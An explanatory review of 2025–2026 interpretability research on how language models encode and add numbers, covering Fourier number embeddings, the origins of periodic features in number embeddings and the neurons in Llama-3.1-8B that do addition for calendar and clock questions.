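In the revised paper, Štefánik and colleagues also dispute the earlier view, based on applying the logit lens to GPT-2-XL, that a model approaches a sum gradually from layer to layer. They think the logit lens misses answers already present in a form the output matrix can't yet decode. Their probes, which can decode this form, recovered the model's correct answers to addition and subtraction problems from its internal states with close to 100% accuracy.

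This is harder to reconcile with their own measurements, which show that in Llama 3.2 3B the average distance between the probed value and the true answer shrinks over the layers for all four operations. The 2025 version described this decrease as gradual refinement, and an appendix to the 2026 version still does.

Both descriptions could be right, because the average error can fall gradually even if the error on each sum drops to zero in one step. Suppose the probe is off by 300 on average until the model finds the answer, and exactly right afterwards. If the model has found no answers by layer 10, half of them by layer 15 and all of them by layer 20, the average error goes from 300 to 150 to 0. Tracking individual sums would show whether each error falls gradually or all at once. The GPT-2-XL result is more informative than an average because it describes individual predictions, in which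 the top-scoring number was often wrong but within 10 of the answer.

However, a near miss doesn't establish that the model has added the two numbers. If a state holds the addends as separate positions on a line, a linear readout, whether from the probes or the logit lens, can add those positions and get roughly the right sum before the model has added anything. An exact answer is better evidence that the model has done the addition, because positions on the line are too imprecise to give one reliably.

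The researchers also looked for layers that damage a correct result. Among the questions that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong, the probe found the right answer in at least one layer for 56.8% of the subtractions, 26.3% of the multiplications and 94.4% of the divisions. Some of these may be correct by chance, since the probe makes a prediction at every layer. But deleting any one of three suspect layers reduced division errors by 27% to 64%. For multiplication, only one of three deletions helped, raising accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. They note that correct readings in the lower layers were very rare, which limits the method.

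### Building the waves by hand

Instead of looking for waves in a trained model, one can put them there and see whether they help. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, did this about eight months after their study of GPT-2-XL. Their Fourier Number Embedding gives every number a single token and represents it by one circle for each decimal place, with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For 27 this gives

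$$\left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 27}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 27}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 27}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 27}{100}\right] = [-0.31,\ -0.95,\ -0.13,\ 0.99],$$

which are four of the nine values in the helix formula. There is no straight line, and there are no waves of period 2 or 5. Decimals need shorter periods, so 4.17 has circles of period 10, 1 and 0.1. The model adds these values, padded with zeros, to the embedding of a general number token.

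The model can't score every possible number at the output, so it predicts each digit separately. For each digit, it compares two entries of its final vector with ten points spaced evenly around a circle and picks the closest match. To answer 82, it must produce the point for 2 in one pair of entries and the point for 8 in another in a single pass.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from random weights with this method and with three others: one token per digit, Llama's usual tokens of up to three digits, and xVal, which multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. The accuracies in their main comparison were:

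| Task | FoNE | Digit tokens | Llama tokens | xVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with decimals | 100% | 99.85% | 97.94% | 0.44% |
| Subtraction | 100% | 99.71% | 91.66% | 3.41% |
| Multiplication | 98.56% | 81.21% | 8.05% | 0% |

FoNE reduced the training data needed by more than it improved accuracy. For addition of six-digit numbers with three decimal places, it reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, while digit tokens and Llama tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. With 3,200 examples, it did better than a pretrained Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on the task. Each pass through the addition data also took about 3 minutes, compared with almost 12 for digit tokens.

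It is less clear how much of this comes from the waves, because FoNE also lines up the decimal places, fits each number into one token and trains the model on every digit of the answer separately. As a partial control, the researchers gave each digit one entry containing its plain value, so that 567 became [5, 6, 7]. This reached 99.3% on the decimal addition task after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after 6. The waves therefore seem to help, mostly by making learning faster. But with the plain code, the model often confused 8 with 9, and normalization makes 999 and 888 nearly identical because their vectors differ only in length. A code with ten separate directions for each digit would avoid this problem and be a better test of whether circles themselves are useful.

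Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of periods. With base period 5 instead of 10, it fell to between 1.5% and 4.7% on all tasks, because 2 and 7 then share a point on the finest circle. Adding periods 2 and 5 to period 10 made almost no difference, so it isn't obvious why language models also learn those two periods. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra waves make the code more robust.

For very long numbers, ordinary floating-point arithmetic is not precise enough to compute the angles, so the number is split into groups of digits and the groups' codes are joined. An eight-layer transformer trained this way on 60-digit addition averaged 97.42% accuracy in a single pass.

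*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) judges both FoNE and xVal unsuitable under its own requirements for number codes, but says FoNE's Fourier code makes addition simple. The code does not simplify multiplication in the same way, because the angle of a product is not the sum of the two angles, which may be why FoNE fell short of 100% on multiplication.

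FoNE shows that a transformer can learn to add from periodic codes with much less data than it needs with ordinary tokens. A pretrained model has to develop such codes from text, and it may add with them differently than a small network trained only on arithmetic does.

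## April 2026: where the periodic features come from

In April 2026, Fu and colleagues examined the training text, the network's design and the training method as possible sources of the periodic features in number embeddings. Four of the five researchers had also co-written the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, and their new results qualify one of its conclusions.

### Spikes in a plain count

They took the Fourier transform of the number embeddings in transformers from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in models of other designs such as Mamba, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. All had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, which don't involve a model, also had spikes at these periods.

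The count has these spikes because people favour round numbers. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more frequent than other numbers of similar size. One reason is that people can use 100 to mean 103, but not 103 to mean 100.

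Suppose that each number ending in 0 occurs four times in a text, each number ending in 5 twice, and every other number once. In the transform at frequency $k/10$, the part that all digits share cancels, and each block of ten numbers contributes

$$3 + (-1)^k.$$

This is 4 for even $k$ (periods 5 and 2.5) and 2 for odd $k$ (periods 10, 10/3 and 2), so a preference for just two last digits produces spikes at every period a last-digit code can have.

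A model could pick up these spikes without learning the digits. It has to give frequent tokens higher scores on average, so training probably encodes each number's frequency in its embedding. That would distinguish 40 from 43, but not 43 from 47.

### A probe for the last digit

Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways in which models can come to resemble one another. In spectral convergence, their embeddings have spikes at the same periods. In geometric convergence, a linear probe can also read $n \bmod T$ from the embeddings. They score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

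$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Whatever the period, a kappa of 0% means the probe does no better than chance, and 100% means it is always right. For the last digit, a kappa of 85% means the probe gets about 87% of numbers right.

They trained several networks of up to 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The last-digit probe scored 85.4 on the best transformer and near 0 on an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Yet the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the counts of how often each number appears in the text, so its embeddings may contain little else about numbers.

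### Why a spike is not enough

At the frequencies $\ell/T$, the Fourier transform multiplies all numbers with the same residue by the same factor. Only the average embedding of each residue, $\mu_r$, therefore affects the result. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at these frequencies, leaving out zero, and $\mu$ is the average of all the embeddings, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

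The power measures how far apart the averages are and does not depend on how widely the individual numbers scatter around them. But a probe works only if that scatter is small compared with the gaps between the averages.

The theorem shows that a spike at period $T$ is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read $n \bmod T$. If the power $\Phi_T$ is zero, no linear probe can classify $n \bmod T$ better than chance. But even when $\Phi_T$ is arbitrarily large, there are embeddings on which the best linear probe is arbitrarily close to chance.

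The first part is slightly too strong as worded. If the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 all have the value 0, then both averages are 0 and there is no power at period 2. Yet the rule "below −0.5 means even" classifies five of the six numbers correctly. Equal averages do imply that no linear probe can be perfect, and that one fitted to all the numbers by ordinary logistic regression learns nothing.

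For the second part, they use embeddings with a single entry,

$$e(n) = A r + B m,$$

where $r$ is the last digit of $n$ and $m$ is the number that remains when one removes it. For 27, $r$ is 7 and $m$ is 2. If $A$ is large and $B$ is tiny, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit. With $A = B = 1$, the clusters overlap:

| $n$ | $r$ | $m$ | $e(n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
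| 13 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 22 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 31 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

No probe of any kind can distinguish these five numbers. For $n$ from 0 to 999, $e(n)$ takes only 109 different values, and a probe can output only one digit for each value. It can therefore get at most 109 of the 1,000 last digits right, compared with 100 by guessing.

The spike remains because $B$ does not change the gaps between the averages. Since $m = (n-r)/10$, the embedding equals $0.1n + 0.9r$, which is a linear trend plus a sawtooth with period 10. The power at period 10 is about 100 times the power at neighbouring frequencies.

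The spike depends on $A$ and $B$ not being too different. With $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, the embedding is $n$, a straight line. It has exactly as much power at period 10 as before, but neighbouring frequencies have about the same amount, so there is no spike. The theorem is about power, which can be large at a period without producing a spike.

The example also requires $A$ and $B$ to lie along one line. In their online summary of the paper, Fu and colleagues describe them as vectors on independent axes, but a probe could then ignore the direction of $B$ and read the digit perfectly. Real embeddings have about a thousand dimensions, so a probe fails on them only if the scatter covers the directions in which the digits' averages differ. This evidently happens in the LSTM, where the ratio of the gaps between the averages to the scatter, measured along the best direction, was about a hundred times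 smaller than in the transformer.

### Removing information from the text

To find out which information in the text makes residues readable, the researchers trained the same transformer under different restrictions. In one experiment, they kept the words but replaced the numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, which preserved how numbers follow one another but broke their connection with the words. In another, they divided each sequence into segments and blocked attention between them, so that a number could interact with the surrounding words but with few or no other numbers. They also tried short context windows. Finally, they replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appears overall.

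| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit | Last digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 | 87% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 | 79% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 75% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 | 58% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 57% |
| One number per segment | 45.0 | 51% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 | 36% |
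| Numbers drawn at random | about 0 | 10% |

The Fourier spectrum was nearly the same in every row, including the last. How often each number appears is thus enough to produce the spikes, while readable digits also depend on the text around the numbers.

The rows for one number per segment and for swapped numbers are the most informative because each isolates one source. With one number per segment, the model can learn only from the words around the number, and the probe still recovers half of the last digits. It recovers about a third with swapped numbers, where the model can learn only from other numbers. Neither source alone accounts for the original result. The comparison probably understates the contribution of other numbers, because the swapped text also contains false pairings of words and numbers that the model must learn to ignore. The short-window results are harder to interpret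 because a model that sees only one neighbouring token is worse at language in general.

These experiments identify kinds of information rather than particular phrases. Words could mark round numbers, since people write "nearly 100" when there are 99, but it is less obvious which words distinguish numbers ending in 3 from those ending in 7.

On the original text, kappa was 96.1 for period 2 but only 63.5 for period 5, even though the last digit determines the remainder modulo 5. A linear probe for period 5 has to group 2 with 7, and these digits lie opposite each other on a period-10 circle. The probe therefore also needs a clean period-5 wave, which this small model seems to have had only in part. Periods 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance.

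### Circles from co-occurring words

A mathematical theory explains how co-occurrence can produce waves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the probability $P_{ij}$ that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and compare it with the value $P_iP_j$ expected if the words were unrelated:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac12\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}.$$

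Earlier work had established that simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors. The new step is an assumption of symmetry. Suppose that for the twelve months, $M_{ij}$ depends only on how many months apart $i$ and $j$ are, so that $M_{ij} = C(i-j)$. Multiplying the table by a wave then gives back the same wave, rescaled:

$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}.$$

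The same is true of the sine, so the eigenvectors come in sine–cosine pairs, and each pair gives a circle with radius proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. If neighbouring months occur together most often, $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. The strongest pattern then places the months once around a circle in calendar order, and this circle can form without any addition of months.

Real text comes close to this symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The number of months between two names accounted for 87% of the variation in the resulting table. In the embeddings, successive months were a median of 31° apart, compared with 30° on an evenly spaced circle. They also extended the theory to other symmetries and correctly predicted how embeddings of the major and minor chords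 in Bach's chorales are arranged.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted all month–month entries from the co-occurrence table, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, so the circle does not depend on months occurring together. Other words had preserved the order, since "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". Similarly, in the experiment with one number per segment, the surrounding words carried some information about last digits.

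But the theory does not yet explain periods 2, 5 and 10. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, Karkada and colleagues assume that co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance. They derive waves whose amplitude decreases steadily as the frequency rises, so no short period stands out. A spike at period 10 would require $C(d)$ to rise at distances of 10, 20 and 30, for instance because 27 occurs near 37 more often than near 35. A preference for round numbers cannot produce the spike in this theory either, because $M$ corrects for how often each word occurs.

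Months also avoid the problem that the theorem exposes, because each calendar position has only one name, so there is no scatter within a group. With numbers, 7, 17, 27 and many others belong to the same group and have to be close together.

### Transformers, recurrent networks and LSTMs

On the original text, the last-digit probe gave these values of kappa for different networks and two optimizers, the rules that turn errors into changes of the weights:

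| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent networks that carry information forward in a running state, as an LSTM does, so recurrence can't be what prevents the LSTM from learning digits. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which give it a residual stream like a transformer's, raised kappa to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even.

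Fu and colleagues trace the improvement to the shape of the scatter. They measure how lopsided it is by dividing the variance in its widest direction by the variance in its narrowest. Residual connections reduced this ratio from 8,569 to 1,048. The spectrum sets an upper and a lower bound on how well the best direction can separate the residues, and these bounds differ by a factor of $T-1$ times the ratio. For the last digit in the original LSTM, that factor is about 77,000, so the spectrum barely constrains what a probe will find.

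The choice of optimizer also mattered, but neither optimizer was better for every network, and a gap as small as Mamba-2's could be due to chance. PPMI and word2vec, two methods that learn mainly from which words occur together, scored 27.1 and 29.3 on the same text. The transformer restricted to one number per segment scored 45.0, so next-token prediction extracts more about digits from the surrounding words than these methods do from all their available co-occurrences.

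### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

The residues are clearly readable in large pretrained models. The researchers probed eight, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and found kappas of at least 98.4 for periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them.

Some of these models also have readable residues for periods unrelated to decimal notation. For period 3, kappa was 99.8 in Llama-3-8B and 99.4 in Mamba-2.8B. DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4 for period 7 and 92.0 for period 9. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Falcon-Mamba-7B is larger than Mamba-2.8B but scored 48.5 for period 3. Reading these residues requires some power at the corresponding periods, but not enough to stand out, so looking only for spikes at 2, 5 and 10 would miss them.

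### Learning from sums alone

Text is not the only possible source. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on nothing but addition, with numbers of up to nine digits split into tokens of three. In 123,456 + 700,700 = 824,156, the last token of the answer comes from 456 + 700 = 1,156, of which the model writes 156 and carries 1. In general, each token of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

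where $\gamma_i$ is 1 if there is a carry from the right and 0 otherwise. Ordinary addition has become modular addition, with 1,000 in the role that 113 had in Nanda and colleagues' small network. Periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, so waves with these periods wrap around at the right place.

These models learned nearly perfect codes for all three periods with either optimizer. They used the same table for input embeddings and output scores, so training them to get each token right modulo 1,000 directly shaped the embeddings. A circular probe for the last digit was right 84% of the time.

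The result was quite different when both addends and the sum were single tokens. The sums never exceed 999, so they never wrap around, and the training examples would be the same whether the model were adding modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. The Muon runs had peaks at periods unrelated to the decimal system, and their probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run eventually generalized to new sums and another never did. The circular probe was right only 11% of the time.

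Nine-digit sums differ from three-digit ones in more than their tokens, so the researchers also compared tokenizers with three-digit and six-digit tokens on the same six-digit sums. Only the three-digit tokens produced the spikes and readable residues. This test is fairer, although a vocabulary with up to a million numbers also gives the model far fewer examples of each number.

Fu and colleagues then changed the number base. With six-digit addition in base 15, probes were perfect for periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. They suggest that this is because 10 and 15, unlike 16, split into factors with no common divisor above 1 (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), which lets a model solve two small problems instead of one large one.

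The base-15 result is strong evidence that the periods come from the notation. The explanation for base 16 is less convincing. The last digit in base 16 still determines whether a number is odd or even, so a period-2 wave would be as valid there as in base 10. Small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 learn circles even though 113 is prime. The base-16 model may also have learned circles, with periods that the probes did not test.

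### What pretraining gave GPT-2-XL

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn Fourier features during pretraining, because GPT-2-XL had none when they trained it from random weights on addition alone. Every number in that experiment was a single token. Addition training with single-token numbers is the only kind that does not reliably produce periodic features, so the negative result doesn't extend to arithmetic in general. Pretraining on text is enough to produce these features, but models can also learn them without it.

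It also matters what counts as a Fourier feature. The spikes that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL's embeddings could have come from token frequencies alone. Probes provide better evidence because they recover the last digit, with a kappa of 99.4 for GPT-2-XL and 99.9 for GPT-2-small. The embedding table that rescued a randomly initialized GPT-2-small in the transplant experiment therefore contained readable last digits. This makes it more plausible that the last-digit information helped, though the table also contained much else.

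Fu and colleagues tested whether readable digits help a model learn addition by fine-tuning two of their own models on six-digit and nine-digit sums. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But the second model had also never seen numbers used meaningfully, so its lack of a digit code may not be the only reason it learned more slowly.

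In a later experiment that changed fewer things at once, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026, *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*) trained small language models on web text in which 2% of the tokens belonged to addition problems. For part of training, they added a penalty for differences between the similarities among the model's representations of the numbers 0 to 999 and those among points on a helix. The helix is the one fitted to GPT-J, with an extra period of 1,000. The penalty pulls the representations into this arrangement without giving the model any answers.

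The helix raised accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over training, from 18.4% to 69.9% in a model with 53 million parameters and from 24.4% to 77.4% in one with 505 million. The same helix with its numbers shuffled made learning worse, so the benefit depends on putting each number in its proper place. The helix also hurt multiplication. The experiment shows that an orderly arrangement of numbers can make addition much easier to learn. It does not show that waves are better than some other digit code, because the helix supplies both the size and the digits of a number.

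## May 2026: the neurons that add in Llama-3.1-8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, reports that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14. It does this largely with neurons that it also uses for "6+8=", and later layers turn 14 into February. Language models arrange the names of the months on a circle, so a model could instead add on that circle directly, going half a turn from August to February. It would not need to treat August as 8, and the step from December to January would be like any other.

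The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. They also gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. Its accuracy on the calendar and clock questions already suggests that it does not rotate around a circle:

| Task | Sum stays within the cycle | Sum goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
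| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

The model does worse when the answer lies past December, as in "three months after November", than when it stays within the year, as in "three months after June" (6 + 3 = 9). On a circle, both are a quarter turn and should be equally easy. Larger offsets account for only part of the gap. Even with offsets of at most 12, the model gets two thirds of the questions right when the answer lies past December.

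### Distributed alignment search

To find where the model combines its two inputs, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS starts from a hypothesis about the computation, written as a small program with named variables, which here are the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. Copying a variable's value from one run of the program into another changes the answer in a known way. DAS searches for a part of the model's internal state that has the same effect when copied between two prompts.

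Suppose that one copies from "three months after January" into "one month after July". The program predicts:

| Variable copied | Resulting question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | One month after January | February |
| Offset | Three months after July | October |
| Resulting month | Three months after January | April |

The share of copies that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

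DAS has to learn which part of the state to copy because a variable need not correspond to any single neuron. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20°:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The network outputs yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. For the inputs 0 and 1, the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is no. If $h_1$ represented the first input, copying its value from a run with two 1s should change the output to yes. That value is 0.60, which brings the total to 1.54, so the output is still no. Rotating the pair back by 20° first makes each coordinate equal to one input, and copying then works every time.

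In Llama, DAS learns a matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length one, which span a small subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If $h_c$ is the state to copy from and $h_o$ the state to copy into, the new state is

$$\tilde h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

Only the coordinates inside the subspace change. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to raise the probability of the answer the program predicts, while the model stays fixed. The researchers trained on 3,584 prompt pairs per task and tested on 512 others. They used at most 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and at most 16 for hours and sums.

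### Before and after MLP 18

The inputs and the result separate most clearly at the last-token position in layer 18. These are the interchange accuracies for the best subspaces just before and just after that layer's MLP:

| Task | First input, before | Offset, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
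| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points. The researchers conclude that MLP 18 combines the inputs on all four tasks. The evidence is less clear for plain sums, because DAS could not cleanly separate the two addends even before the MLP. The model may already have started to combine them.

The researchers also used probes to look for the month and weekday circles. They found the circle throughout the network at the month or weekday token, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had appeared. This is evidence against addition on the month circle, although the probes searched only the five directions with the most variation and could have missed a fainter circle.

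### From August to 14 to February

If the model turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8, its state after layer 18 should be interchangeable with the state for "6+8=". To test this, the researchers joined the result subspaces that DAS had learned for months and for sums and copied states within the combined subspace.

Copying from "6+8=" into a month question should produce February. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours, and the rate for months was close to its normal accuracy. Copying in the other direction should make a prompt such as "23+51=" produce 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never made a month more likely as the answer. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently, although both lead to March, so it had not yet subtracted 12 from the larger sum.

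Copying into sums also shows where some of the model's mistakes come from. Llama often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but when the researchers copied from month prompts it had answered incorrectly, it gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum, such as 30, into a month.

Copying from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes 114 became the more likely of the two. The extra 100 has no established explanation. The researchers suggest that the copied state has no hundreds digit because the model never needs one for months. This is consistent with the periods they later found in layer 18, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. The hundreds digit might then come from the prompt that receives the copy. If so, 114 should be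 more likely than 14 mainly when that prompt's sum is over 100.

The results for weekdays are messier. Copying from weekday questions into sums gave results too large by 4, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, numbering the days from Saturday as 0 worked best. The two numberings are more compatible than they look, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 fall at the same point on circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The researchers say they do not understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

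### Turning the sum on its circles

The next question is what form the sum takes. For each period $T$ from 1 to 150, the researchers trained two linear probes on plain sums, one for the sine and one for the cosine:

$$\mathbf w_{\sin}\cdot\mathbf h + b_{\sin} \approx \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}, \qquad \mathbf w_{\cos}\cdot\mathbf h + b_{\cos} \approx \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}.$$

The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring periods, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because they fit decimal notation and earlier work. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they found the same decimal circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for the sum had no circles of period 20 or 50, which might help explain why it fitted Llama less well than GPT-J.

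To find out whether the model uses these circles, the researchers changed the angles. For a target sum $n'$, the new angle at each period is $\theta_T = 2\pi n'/T$. If the probes currently read $\hat s_T$ and $\hat c_T$, the radius is $r_T = \sqrt{\hat s_T^2 + \hat c_T^2}$, and the new state is

$$\tilde{\mathbf h} = \mathbf h + \sum_T\left[\frac{\alpha r_T\sin\theta_T-\hat s_T}{\lVert\mathbf w_{\sin}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf w_{\sin} + \frac{\alpha r_T\cos\theta_T-\hat c_T}{\lVert\mathbf w_{\cos}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf w_{\cos}\right].$$

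With $\alpha = 1$, this rotates the point on each circle to the target angle and leaves its distance from the centre unchanged. For "Four months after March", the sum is 7, so rotating the points to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June.

On average, steering moved probability to the intended answer on all four tasks. This was a demanding test because the probes were trained only on plain sums but were used to change answers about months. However, the steering required $\alpha = 10$, which makes each circle ten times its natural size, and results still varied from prompt to prompt. It worked on "seven months after January" for most targets and largely failed on "three months after January". The researchers infer that these waves alone may not override the rest of the computation. Other parts of the state probably still point to the original sum, and the enlarged circles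 have to outweigh them. The experiment shows that later layers can decode the angles, but not that the angles determine the answer at their normal strength.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Llama's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron has two input vectors instead of one. Neuron $i$ has a gate vector $\mathbf g_i$, an up vector $\mathbf u_i$ and a down vector $\mathbf d_i$, and the MLP's output is

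$$\sum_i \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf g_i\cdot\mathbf h)\,(\mathbf u_i\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The neuron writes in the direction of its down vector, and the product in front of that vector determines how much it writes.

The researchers looked for neurons that write into the subspace containing the result. For each neuron in MLP 18, they divided the length of the part of $\mathbf d_i$ inside the DAS subspace by the full length of $\mathbf d_i$. A random direction would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. They set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for plain sums, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. For months, weekdays and hours, 16, 15 and 26 neurons passed. All of these were among the 28 except one hours neuron.

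They then tested the 28 neurons by setting them to zero, by setting all the other neurons in MLP 18 to zero instead, and by reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity. For months, weekdays and hours, these figures cover offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept in MLP 18 | Sign reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
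| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Zeroing 28 neurons did far more damage than zeroing the thousands of others in the same MLP, so the damage cannot come just from the unnatural state that zeroing creates. Zeroing the 28 also hurt accuracy on differently worded questions, such as one about a deadline on a certain weekday, where it fell from 40.8% to 22.4%.

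The 28 neurons are only part of Llama's mechanism for addition. The experiments left all the other layers intact, and the model got almost a quarter of the sums right without these neurons. When only the 28 remained in MLP 18, most of the new errors involved two large addends. The researchers think their threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

### 18 + 4 on four circles

Each of the 28 neurons is periodic in the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes into the plane that the probes found for the same period. The selection did not guarantee this match, because it was based only on where a neuron writes, not on when it is active. Groups with different periods write in perpendicular directions, so they hardly interfere.

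Within a group, no single neuron gives the answer. Each contributes an arrow along its down vector, with a length and sign that depend on its activity, and the arrows add up to one that points to the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the correct angles are:

| Period | 22 mod $T$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

The combined arrows pointed roughly in these directions. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive. The circles for the four shorter periods place 2 and 22 at the same angles, so they cannot distinguish 02:00 from 22:00. Something outside the 28 neurons must tell them apart, either other neurons in MLP 18 or information about size elsewhere in the model.

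Only two neurons have period 2. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. Zeroing both neurons moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity, as one would expect from losing a period-2 wave.

Individually, many of these neurons would look like Nikankin and colleagues' modulo heuristics, but together they carry out the Clock in the looser sense.

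### How a gate can supply the products

In the strict sense, the Clock requires multiplying sines and cosines of the two inputs, as in $\cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. A gated neuron can do this almost directly. Suppose its gate vector reads $z = \cos x$ from the residual stream and its up vector reads $v = \cos y$. The neuron computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,v$, which contains the product but distorts it. A second neuron with both input vectors reversed removes the distortion:

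$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,v + \mathrm{SiLU}(-z)(-v) = v\left[\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} + \frac{z}{1+e^{z}}\right] = zv.$$

The two fractions in the bracket always add up to $z$, so the pair computes $\cos x\cos y$ exactly. Other pairs can supply the remaining products, and the down vectors add them with the right signs. For 18 + 4 at period 5, the angles are 216° and 288°, and the cosine of the sum is

$$(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81,$$

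which is the cosine of 144°, as it should be. A trained network doesn't need such exact pairs, because several neurons with different phases can cancel one another's distortions.

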